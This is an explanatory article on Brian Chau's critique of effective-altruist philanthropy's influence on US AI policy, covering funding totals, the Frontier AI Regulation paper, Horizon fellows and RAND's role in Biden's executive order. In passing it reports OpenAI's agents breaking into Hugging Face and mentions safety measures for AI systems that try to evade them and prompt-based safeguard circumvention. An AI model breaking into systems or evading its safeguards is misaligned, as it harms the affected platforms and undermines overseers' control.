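# Brian Chau's critique of effective-altruist funding of AI policy

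## Who is Brian Chau, and who pays for the groups he criticises?

Brian Chau is a writer, programmer and former think-tank director who opposes AI safety regulation in the United States. From 2023 on, he argued that a few wealthy donors were funding a network of research institutes, fellowships and lobbying groups that was pushing Washington and California towards harmful AI rules. These donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Part of the movement sees AI as a threat to human survival. The largest donor is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

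### Chau and the Alliance for the Future

Chau graduated from the University of Waterloo in Canada, has a background in pure mathematics, and worked as a software and machine-learning engineer. He writes From the New World, a newsletter and podcast on Substack. It used to run at cactus.substack.com. Its motto, according to SideStack, a directory of Substack newsletters, is "See the world as it is, not as you wish it to be."

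Chau's first posts on AI were about political bias in chatbots. He turned to regulation in 2023 but stayed interested in bias. When he launched a think tank the next year, he and his colleagues blamed federal policy for the political slant of Google's models. On CSPI's podcast in March 2024, he explained why he did not worry about the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. He argued that many of the people who write about it reason from flawed analogies and know little about the technology. He worried more that AI would repeat the history of nuclear power, where he thought regulation had halted progress.

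The think tank was the Alliance for the Future, which opened in Washington in early 2024 with Chau as executive director. Its chairman, Perry Metzger, and another board member, Guillaume Verdon, each run an AI start-up. Verdon also founded effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology, above all AI, to advance as fast as possible. The third board member, Jon Askonas, teaches politics at the Catholic University of America.

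The Alliance for the Future told the public almost nothing about its funding. In its launch post, it asked readers to donate and described itself as a 501(c)(4), the American tax category for "social welfare" organisations, which may lobby freely and need not publish their donors' names. Neither that post nor the Alliance's *About Us* page, which introduces its board and staff, names a funder. Withholding names is lawful and common, and it is not evidence that AI companies paid. It is awkward, though, because the same post warns of a "well-funded opposition". Open Philanthropy publishes most of its grants individually, so anyone can check claims about them, but nobody outside the Alliance can check who funds Chau's side.

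Chau still held the position in late January 2025, according to the notes to a podcast interview, Unsupervised Learning's *Brian Chau* (2025). By that June, when Arena magazine published his *Mr. DeepSeek Goes to Washington* (2025), his author's note described him as the founder of a "stealth" AI start-up, meaning one that has not yet shown its product in public. The Alliance now lists him among its alumni. He continued to make his argument in his newsletter, From the New World. One post criticises AI 2027, a forecast from April 2025 that ends, in one version, with an AI killing most people with biological weapons. Chau called it "more grounded in severe mental illness than empirical reality".

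### Effective altruism and its main funder

Effective altruism took shape in Oxford around 2012, with the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord among its founders. Its standard example of good giving is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bed nets in sub-Saharan Africa and lets donors compare the cost with the number of lives saved. Some members extended this reasoning, arguing that if people in the far future matter too, even a small cut in the chance of losing that future might do more good than any number of bed nets. Adherents call this view longtermism. Their main concern is existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. They worry about nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and many of them consider advanced AI the greatest danger.

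Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that it had given away about $7 billion by September 2026. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that the effective-altruist label "definitely has a lot of baggage", but that the organisation funds a lot of the movement's infrastructure. Chau's habit of describing the funder as part of the movement is therefore reasonable.

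People dispute whether the movement was ever sincere about poverty. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has spent years mapping AI-risk groups, argues in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* that the movement used bed nets to attract recruits whom its leaders meant from the start to convert to the cause of AI risk. She cites many forum posts as evidence. In one from 2013, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky valued the rest of the movement only for bringing more people into "the actual plot". The posts do show that several leading figures ranked existential risk first and preferred to talk about poverty in public.

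The spending fits less well with her account of global health giving as a decoy. AI did take the larger share in 2025. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) puts nearly $490 million of Coefficient Giving's roughly $840 million in grants that year under "long-term and existential risk", overwhelmingly AI safety, against about $150 million for global health and development. But the balance shifted back in 2026. About half of the $2 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to give that year was a single allocation to the health charities that GiveWell recommends, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. At the end of November, Reid (2026) announced further funding in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, with $2 billion of it for malaria. The commitments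 for 2026 to 2028 total $4.5 billion.

### What the network consists of

A few grantmakers supply most of the philanthropic money for AI safety. Besides Open Philanthropy, they include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which draws on the fortune of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors on where to give. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this concentration in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published shortly before it was renamed Coefficient Giving. Its staff described Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding and asked other donors to correct the two organisations' blind spots. They also wanted more funders because many of the groups they fund do not want most of their budget to come from one source, and because some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy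 "may not be a good fit for Good Ventures".

The research institutes do different kinds of work. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compiles data on semiconductors and AI investment for policymakers, and the Center for a New American Security has studied how to build controls into AI chips. Redwood Research is a technical laboratory that develops safety measures meant to work even when an AI system tries to get round them. When OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate. Redwood received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, which adds greatly to any total for "AI safety" but does not pay for meetings with legislators.

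The ML Alignment and Theory Scholars (MATS) fellowship pairs newcomers to safety research with experienced mentors. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg, Time and the Guardian and pays their salaries, partly with money from Open Philanthropy (Washington Examiner, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*). The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a similar program in congressional offices and federal agencies.

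The lobbying and advocacy groups are the smallest part of the network, and their funding is the hardest to trace. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit with Open Philanthropy funding, registered its first federal lobbyist in 2023, and its lobbying arm later co-sponsored California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, an article for the news site Semafor, that the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute had met two dozen lawmakers within about two months of its launch. The institute's first money came from anonymous donors in technology and finance. Eric Gastfriend, co-founder of another new group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, said at the time that he was paying for everything himself.

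Matsakis's account ties these two groups to effective altruism through the personal histories of Gastfriend and Daniel Colson. Gastfriend had co-founded a student effective-altruism group at Harvard. Colson, who leads the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, once helped run a project to start such groups at every college, though he has since tried to distance himself from the movement. A critic who counts shared beliefs and old associations will therefore find a much larger network than one who counts grants. That critic may be right that the people in it think alike, but their beliefs and associations don't show that one donor funds the network.

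Old grants also make it hard to say who funds a group. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that Humans First, a campaign by Trump supporters for AI regulation, grew out of a CAIS project with early Open Philanthropy money. Amy Kremer, who leads Humans First, replied that Moskovitz had not given to CAIS for several years and that the campaign had separated from CAIS before she arrived. "We have not taken any money from him," she said.

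### Why the totals run from $330 million to $5.9 billion

The lowest of the well-known totals is also the narrowest, covering only one donor's cumulative spending. Matsakis wrote in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million "to prevent harms from future AI models", but she gave no starting year or breakdown. The Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference work and a weak source, gives a nearly identical figure of $336 million since 2017, or about 12 per cent of everything Open Philanthropy gave over that period. The two figures probably rest on the same grants.

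Matsakis used her figure to show that Open Philanthropy was a leading backer of "technology policy work", but the sum also includes technical research on making AI systems safe, a field in which Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million in 2024 alone, according to the wiki. The policy portion also extends beyond like-minded campaigners. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* treats AI governance as including work that may reduce catastrophic risks from AI "regardless of whether that work is itself motivated by" such concerns. A governance grant is therefore only weak evidence of what the recipient believes, although it does indicate what the donor hoped for.

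Weiss-Blatt's total, over $1 billion, covers more donors. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) lists Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange, whose giving ended when he was arrested for fraud in 2022. Weiss-Blatt showed her arithmetic in a post on X, a copy of which is in the link collection *Test Information Space*. Two earlier summaries of public data gave totals of $500 million and $883 million, but neither included $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group and grantmaker that also campaigns on AI risk. Adding that sum raises the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

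The Future of Life Institute accounts for between two fifths and three fifths of the total, depending on which summary is used. The $665 million was cryptocurrency that Buterin donated in 2021. Adding it to other donors' grants mixes money received with money spent. The total has no fixed period, and it covers efforts to study existential risk from AI as well as efforts to reduce it, so it includes university laboratories and blogs as well as lobbyists.

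David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, nonetheless treated the billion as "propaganda money" that had turned Americans against the technology. A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy said it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage the risks of AI and realise its benefits. The spokesperson was replying to Sacks and Weiss-Blatt, not to Chau, and did not address the size of the sum.

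The Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group that supports Trump's "America First" programme, published the largest figure in April 2026. *The $43 Billion Machine* adds $5.9 billion already spent to $37.8 billion in pledges. Most of the pledged money depends on the founders of the AI company Anthropic selling shares and keeping a promise to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. The $5.9 billion covers six years, the Washington Examiner reported, and combines nonprofit grants with political donations, lobbying and what the group calls dark money. It also includes money from donors such as Reid Hoffman and Reed Hastings, technology billionaires with broad political interests.

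By far the largest item appears to be $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving, about two thirds of the total. That figure covers the grantmaker's giving for every purpose, including malaria nets and farm animal welfare. Political donations come to $611 million, or roughly a tenth. Yet the Bull Moose Project's president, Aiden Buzzetti, said in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence* that effective-altruist groups had spent the entire sum, rounded up to $6 billion, "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". His own organisation's summary does not support that claim, and the total is close to useless as a measure of spending on AI policy. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) reports $1.25 billion from six grantmakers in 2025 alone, but that is also a total for all causes.

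None of these counts separates AI policy from other spending, so they don't show how much money went into shaping laws. Coefficient Giving's staff estimate that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about twenty times as large as philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for the whole AI safety and security field in 2024, including policy, technical research and training. Chau's Alliance warned that year of think tanks and universities "with billions of dollars in backing". That could be true of the total budgets of places like Georgetown, or of Moskovitz's fortune, but the money anyone had traced to AI risk was closer to $1 billion, and only part of that paid for policy work.

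## What did Chau say these groups wanted?

Chau said that the donor-funded groups wanted the state to control who may build advanced AI, and that their plans would lead to totalitarian control over research and software. He made this case piecemeal, in newsletter posts and in the manifesto of the Alliance for the Future. Put in order, the argument has five steps:

1. A few wealthy donors pay for the groups. In its manifesto, the Alliance for the Future described its opponents as "well-funded activists" from established research centres, universities and think tanks.
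2. People in the groups share a belief that AI threatens all of humanity. Chau attributes this belief to "EA-affiliated" researchers in From the New World's *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, a post from 2023.
3. The belief leads them to seek controls on AI research and published models, as well as on harmful uses. Chau argues this in From the New World's *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*.
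4. Politicians hear few other voices. The manifesto warns of the activists' connections in Washington, London and Brussels, and presents the Alliance as the voice of "ordinary users, builders, and founders".
5. Regulatory capture and a loss of freedom follow. Chau makes this claim in both posts and in the manifesto.

Regulatory capture usually means bending regulation to serve a private interest or faction instead of the public. Chau uses the term for two different processes. The manifesto is about established companies that want new agencies and licensing schemes to lock out competitors. In the post on totalitarianism, he also fears the reverse, that officials will take control of the companies and use them to censor people, as he thinks happened with social media. Both could happen at once, but lobbying by OpenAI or Google would support the first claim, while official pressure over what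 chatbots may write would support the second.

The Alliance proposed instead to punish harmful acts committed with AI and leave the tools alone. When someone commits fraud with software written in C++, the police go after the fraudster, and nobody restricts the programming language. The Alliance compared AI to statistics, a set of methods that companies will use everywhere and that no single department could sensibly manage.

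Chau gave a reason to doubt that effective altruists dominated the debate. In the post on hardware, he wrote that other opponents of AI, such as socialists and special interests, can have far more power despite having worse arguments, and that the focus on effective altruists is "sometimes unwarranted". He thought effective altruists had the most influence inside the AI companies. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that the network might be "boxing out other worries", but these were presumably other worries about AI, which could also have led to regulation. If politicians ever heard mainly from one side, it did not last long. A later Politico article appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum under the heading *In DC a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. One commenter there complained that the reporter treated industry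 lobbying as business as usual and philanthropy as possibly nefarious.

### The paper that Chau called totalitarian

Chau's main example was *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a research paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and 22 colleagues. He linked to it in a post subtitled "Reading A Paper By EAs, For EAs" and wrote that they had independently concluded that "total authoritarianism is necessary".

The paper is about "frontier" models, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that regulators might start with models trained using more than a very large amount of computing, and mention 10^26 arithmetic operations, perhaps more than any developer had used by then. They want governments to support the writing of safety standards, require information from developers, and make sure that developers comply.

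Ways to make developers comply range from voluntary certification to fines and, at the strictest, licences. A government could require a licence to release a model widely, as it does for a new drug, or to develop one at all. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities and let outside experts examine them. If a model posed severe risks that its developer could not reduce, the developer would keep it off the market and consider deleting it. A model with no severe risks would face no extra restrictions.

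Anderljung and colleagues consider licensing justified only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They add that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers excessively. They explicitly warn against regulatory capture, although Chau claimed that they "directly say they want regulatory capture". Their suggested remedies include a waiting period before former regulators may work for the companies they regulated. They also propose subsidies to help small developers comply, and say that lawmakers should combat regulation's tendency to strengthen incumbents.

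The paper's author list supports Chau better than its text does. Eight of the 24 authors give an affiliation with an AI company or its research arm: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, and one each with Microsoft and Cohere. A ninth worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. People with ties to the leading companies therefore helped design rules that would bind those companies' future rivals, and a reader could find that worrying without thinking them dishonest.

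"By EAs, for EAs" is a less accurate description. It fits the Centre for the Governance of AI, where the lead author works, and the authors thank Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, both then at Open Philanthropy, for feedback or input. But the other authors include academics from Toronto and Harvard, two people from the law firm Akin Gump and a fellow of the Brookings Institution. They wrote the paper together, so they did not reach their conclusions independently. According to a note on the first page, the listed authors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

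Chau also rewrote the paper's three central problems as "synonyms for freedom". Anderljung and colleagues' first problem is that dangerous abilities can appear without warning, which Chau turned into the ease of using machine learning to innovate. Their second is that people find ways round a model's safeguards, for example with carefully worded prompts. Chau's version is that machine learning is easy to build upon, which leaves out the misuse. He is more accurate about the third, the rapid spread of models through theft, copying and open release. Anderljung and colleagues call open release an important public good, but they would hold back the most dangerous models until developers can show that release is safe. Chau disagrees with that restriction and sees a constitutional right to share such software.

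He ended with a sentence in quotation marks in which the authors declare that "freedom is the enemy and must be eliminated". Nothing like it appears in the paper. Chau was presumably being sarcastic, but he had promised near the start to quote the paper verbatim for most of the article, so a hurried reader could take the line as genuine.

The paper proposes a large extension of state power. Officials could stop a company from building a model because of what it might be able to do, before it had hurt anyone. The authors also admit that their definition of a frontier model is too imprecise for a law. That is a serious objection, but it does not make the plan totalitarian, since governments already license airlines, banks and drug makers. Chau conceded that the plan was aimed at AI and hardware companies and spared normal users, so his remaining argument is a prediction that the controls would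 spread.

Some readers who worried about AI thought the paper was too mild. In a LessWrong discussion, also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, one of them was disappointed with the passage on penalties and wanted government auditors to check training runs and stop those that broke the rules. A defender of the paper replied that a broad coalition of authors often produces weaker recommendations, but said the coalition was worth it. The defender also thought that loud calls for regulation from industry were counterproductive because people may suspect ulterior motives, as Chau did.

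### From chips to software

Chau's post on hardware discusses a second paper, about governing AI through computing power. The paper argues that the chips used to train advanced AI are a good point of control because they are easy to detect and count, and because very few companies make them. Chau agreed. Buying thousands of chips requires a deal with one of a few suppliers, while anyone can copy an algorithm from a published paper. He called a neutral limit on computing power the best theoretical compromise between effective altruists and people who want faster progress, but he doubted it would happen because he expected special interests to shape any real law.

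Chau complained that effective altruists "do not want to stop at hardware". The passage he quotes supports part of this. The paper predicts rules on how companies deploy AI and also calls for rules on its development, because a finished model is easy to copy and hard to trace. Chau says that regulating "algorithms" means threatening to arrest people who publish papers or code. The quoted passage doesn't propose this, and a rule on how a company trains a large model is very different from a ban on publishing research.

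Chau had a stronger case when he described a "compute reserve" as nationalisation. Under this idea, a government would buy most or all of the leading manufacturers' best chips at market price. The manufacturers would keep their factories and income, but officials would decide who gets the chips, so the effect on an AI developer would be much the same as nationalisation. The paper raised the idea only as a possibility.

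In the same From the New World post, Chau wrote that effective altruists restrict freedom only to prevent a catastrophe, and that they usually look for solutions in good faith. Although he spoke of totalitarianism, he did not accuse them of wanting power for its own sake. He disagrees with them largely about whether the catastrophe is likely.

### Has AI progress slowed down?

Chau gave his reasons for doubting it in *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning Part 1*, written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's latest model. He argued that much of the recent progress had come from hardware that does many calculations at once and from low-level code tailored to that hardware, and that engineers could make these gains only once. He compared the older methods to a nuclear power plant that runs a giant flashlight, which shines on solar panels that supply the public. Removing the flashlight saves a great deal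 of energy, but it can be removed only once.

Chau said the other limit was money. He cited an estimate that training a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, would cost about $300 million. A model ten times larger would cost about $30 billion, a hundred times as much. He concluded that AI progress was slowing or about to slow, and that economic forecasts should assume AI capabilities would stay close to what they were then. He put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 5 per cent. He used Open Philanthropy's definition of the term, which is AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at roughly human cost or less.

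The most substantial direct reply came from a reader of Chau's cross-post on the Effective Altruism Forum, who saw no strong evidence that the sources of growth in computing were running out. The reader expected AI programming assistants to speed up work on both algorithms and low-level code. The reader had also once predicted a slowdown, but lost confidence after others' forecasts did better, and now called one possible, "perhaps even likely". Chau had asked effective altruists to lower their estimates, but the reader answered that even a modest chance of rapid progress meant safety work had to prepare for human-level AI arriving within a few years.

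Chau brought the same forecast to his work in Washington. On Upstream's *E56* (2024), he talked with Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, about his effort to base AI policy on "informed AI optimism". The show notes linked to the article. In January 2025 he was still telling Unsupervised Learning that scaling had begun to bring diminishing returns.

Progress can stay fast while returns diminish, as the essayist Gwern Branwen argued in a comment on Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*. Branwen wrote that returns in AI had diminished from the start, and that developers had measured the decline and planned around it. They use a power law, in which a model's error is proportional to computing raised to a small negative power. If that power were −0.05, ten times the computing would cut the error by about 11 per cent, and cutting the remaining error by another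 11 per cent would require ten times as much again. But a small fall in average error can be enough for a model to succeed at a task it previously failed, and developers have kept paying for more computing.

Besides training larger models, they now let models practise on problems with checkable answers and work for longer on each task. A writer for the research group Forethought has described methods that keep improving a model's results as it uses more computing per task, even beyond any amount it used in training, and expected the ceiling to rise further. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten said that in three years AI had gone from failing to count to ten consistently to winning mathematics competitions.

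Chau wrongly predicted that capabilities would stay close to those of 2023. The year 2043 is still far off, but his estimate for it of below 5 per cent made sense only if progress was about to level off, which did not happen.

The mistake affected Chau's view of the risks, including cyberattacks. Anderljung and colleagues had listed "unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities" among the dangers of future models, meaning that AI would do the hacking. Chau took them to mean that hackers would attack people's AI systems, and answered that such attacks were "far from catastrophic". According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Anthropic delayed the general release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, and first gave it to selected corporations so that they could build defences. Three months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Neither event was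 a catastrophe, but both suggest that the danger was real. The Mythos release also bears out one of Chau's fears, since Amazon, Apple and Microsoft got a powerful model before the public did, although in this case the developer chose to restrict access.

Fast AI progress does not prove that AI will cause human extinction, and some of Chau's objections did not depend on progress slowing. He argued, for example, that people who want to build a biological weapon are held back mainly by the need for equipment and the danger of killing themselves. Better models do not remove those obstacles, though they may help people get around them.

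Donors can have influence whether or not they are right about AI, because a grant pays a researcher's salary or a lobbyist's fee either way. Whether that influence does harm depends much more on the facts about the technology. If AI had stalled in 2023, strict licensing would have burdened developers for little benefit, and the Alliance's rule of punishing the criminal and leaving the tool alone would probably have been enough. If a model can help an amateur start a pandemic, punishment comes too late, and donors who had pushed for early testing would have done a public service. Even a real danger can lead to a bad law that covers too much or mainly protects large companies. To show harm, Chau therefore has to identify particular rules that the donors' money helped bring about and the damage those rules did.

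## Did donor-funded groups and staffers shape federal AI policy?

The Alliance for the Future's manifesto, which set out Chau's charge about Washington, did not name any donor, congressional office or staff member. Its only example of federal AI policy at work was Google, which it said had cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as a motive for its content policies. But in the passage the Alliance quoted, Google wrote only that it had chosen external groups for their expertise in areas that included those listed in the order.

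The names and sums come mostly from Brendan Bordelon, who covered the technology industry's lobbying for Politico. In October 2023, his article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described the Horizon fellows, whose salaries came from Open Philanthropy. In December he reported on the RAND Corporation, a large policy research institute. The Alliance's manifesto doesn't mention Politico, Horizon or RAND. Chau may well have read Bordelon's reports, but nothing shows that he relied on them.

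Other critics made similar charges for different reasons. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accused effective-altruist think tanks of using their access to Biden's White House to promote an arms race with China. The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024) objected to overregulation at home and treated the appointment of the researcher Paul Christiano to the federal AI Safety Institute as infiltration.

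### How the Horizon money reached Congress

Horizon grew out of a fellowship that Open Philanthropy ran itself. In 2021, Open Philanthropy invited applications from people interested in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology, and offered them six to twelve months in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank. It publicly explained that government policy would shape these technologies and that managing their long-term effects was one of its top priorities.

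Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* lists $2,869,940 for the first group of fellows. The money went to the fellows, organisations that hosted them, and the cost of running the program. The consultants who ran it then set up Horizon as a separate body that could pay the salaries. Good Ventures gave Horizon another $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

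Fellows seeking placements in Congress trained in Washington for three weeks, then had three more to find an office. The program's staff coached them and made introductions, but those who found no office had to leave. The donor therefore chose the pool of fellows from which each office could pick. An office that took a fellow gained a full-time worker at no cost. Bordelon cites the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the law that lets nonprofits pay people who work in Congress and federal agencies.

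By October 2023, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence for advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. The Washington Examiner reported that by late 2025 Horizon had placed fellows with nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices.

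It is much harder to say what the fellows wrote. Open Philanthropy had listed "drafting legislation" among a congressional fellow's duties, and Bordelon thought the fellows appeared to be directly involved in writing AI bills. Heinrich's office answered that its fellow always worked under senior aides. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI, and a Commerce Committee aide said the committee's fellow had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and science funding. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan. None of them identified a clause that a fellow wrote.

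The clearest link is to controls on chip exports. Horizon credits a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee with work "supporting export controls" in its profile of her. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Legislators later added it to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Banks's office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether his fellow had helped to shape the act. Even if the fellow did help, Banks may have picked someone who shared his existing distrust of chip sales to China.

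### RAND and Biden's executive order

The evidence for RAND's influence is better, because its own staff acknowledged some of that influence. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, and Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist there, had both worked on technology policy in Biden's White House. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, and he used it for a policy training program and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million that October, again at his discretion. Open Philanthropy also gave RAND a gift for biosecurity, which Bordelon put at $10 million and Open Philanthropy lists at $14 million.

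In the month of the first gift, Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several people in another philanthropic network. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, that it was "not a RAND report", and that the recipients should keep it off the public internet. RAND told Bordelon the plan was not yet final. In September Alstott testified to a Senate panel about existential risks from AI. Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

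Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required large AI developers and cloud providers to share safety information with the government (Dougall and Ostrowski 2024, *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*). Days earlier, Matheny had told a meeting at RAND that its analyses had "informed" a key executive action he expected the following week. In December, Politico reported that Alstott and others at RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section on safety. A RAND spokesperson described their contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

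The dispute is therefore over how much RAND contributed. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, relied on Bordelon's reports, not on Chau, when he wrote to Matheny in September 2024. Cruz said in the letter that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The match is striking, but an adviser can also recommend what officials already plan to do. The six recommendations were also a small part of the order, which directed agencies to take more than 100 actions, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding*. The order did not include the licences that Alstott had promoted in April.

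Cruz weakened his case by calling Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, when its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He also asked the Justice Department to find out whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British institute, should have registered as a foreign agent. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) gives the centre's lobbying of federal officials as one reason. A researcher at the centre led the paper that Chau called totalitarian.

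Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the White House before RAND received these gifts, so the donors' money probably did not get them their access. It funded the institutions that employed such people between government jobs. Ben Buchanan also came from one of these institutions. Matheny had brought him into the White House from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan became one of the main designers of Biden's limits on chip exports.

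Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed it every month, according to documents in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Taxpayers ultimately paid for his work. Buchanan said he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The newspaper cautioned that donors often support people who already agree with them. Much of this influence did not last, because Trump revoked the 2023 order when he returned to office in January 2025 and his administration later rescinded Biden's rule on chip exports.

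### The conflict-of-interest objection

Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, told Bordelon that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest or draft laws that might benefit its backers. He described the AI industry as "inserting its staffers into Congress". David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked only for full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He thought paying them through Horizon looked like a way to hide it.

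Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licences would entrench these companies because few others could afford to comply.

Horizon and RAND responded to Bordelon rather than to Chau. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, said that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. He pointed to older programs that also pay for congressional fellows, such as TechCongress. RAND's spokesperson said that strict rules kept funders from influencing its analysis.

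Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, called the idea of a profit motive "misguided". He argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and help smaller ones, which would not have to follow them. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic shares into philanthropy. In 2025 he moved the shares, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

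These answers address the concern about profit better than the concern about ideas. Stretton's objection covers policy interests as well as money, and Open Philanthropy had said that it cared about the long-term effects of AI. In a document last updated in August 2022, it said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", though it also said the program valued "ideological diversity" and required no particular worldview. People with little interest in such risks were presumably less likely to apply, so the program could favor people who shared Open Philanthropy's concerns without testing their beliefs. But disclosure would be easier to defend than Stretton's rule, which would exclude many fellows because few people pay for AI expertise in Congress without caring about AI policy.

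Muehlhauser gave an account of the funding in late 2024, in reply to rumours among effective altruists. He acknowledged that Good Ventures was reluctant to fund some conservative advocacy, but wrote that Open Philanthropy also recommended grants to other donors. He said that his team had spent years looking for promising groups on the right and that millions of dollars were available for them, but that the team had found few it wanted to back. He added that some grantees, such as Horizon fellows, regularly worked with Republicans. One critic replied that Good Ventures' reluctance discouraged people from starting groups on the right.

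In a later post, Muehlhauser credited most concrete progress on the worst AI risks, such as chip export controls and government AI safety institutes, to "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". As a grantmaker, he had reason to think well of quiet policy work, and he did not claim that Open Philanthropy had paid for all of it. Still, a senior figure at the main funder was saying that people who shared its concerns had changed government policy largely out of public view, which is much of what Chau alleged.

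### How coordinated were the groups?

There is some direct evidence of groups working together. A person familiar with the matter told Matsakis in 2023 that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was coordinating with the Center for a New American Security. Open Philanthropy had funded the Center directly and the Institute through another group. Neither think tank replied to Matsakis, and she did not say what they were coordinating. Think tanks often work together on research, so this falls well short of showing a common plan.

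Donors campaigning to pass laws would probably have paid for more lobbyists. In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who led an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, used the websites and LinkedIn pages of organisations working on AI governance in the United States to estimate their staffing. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. The ratio was still nearly three to one after he allowed for the time researchers spend on advocacy. He also complained that most of the research did not even comment on a particular law.

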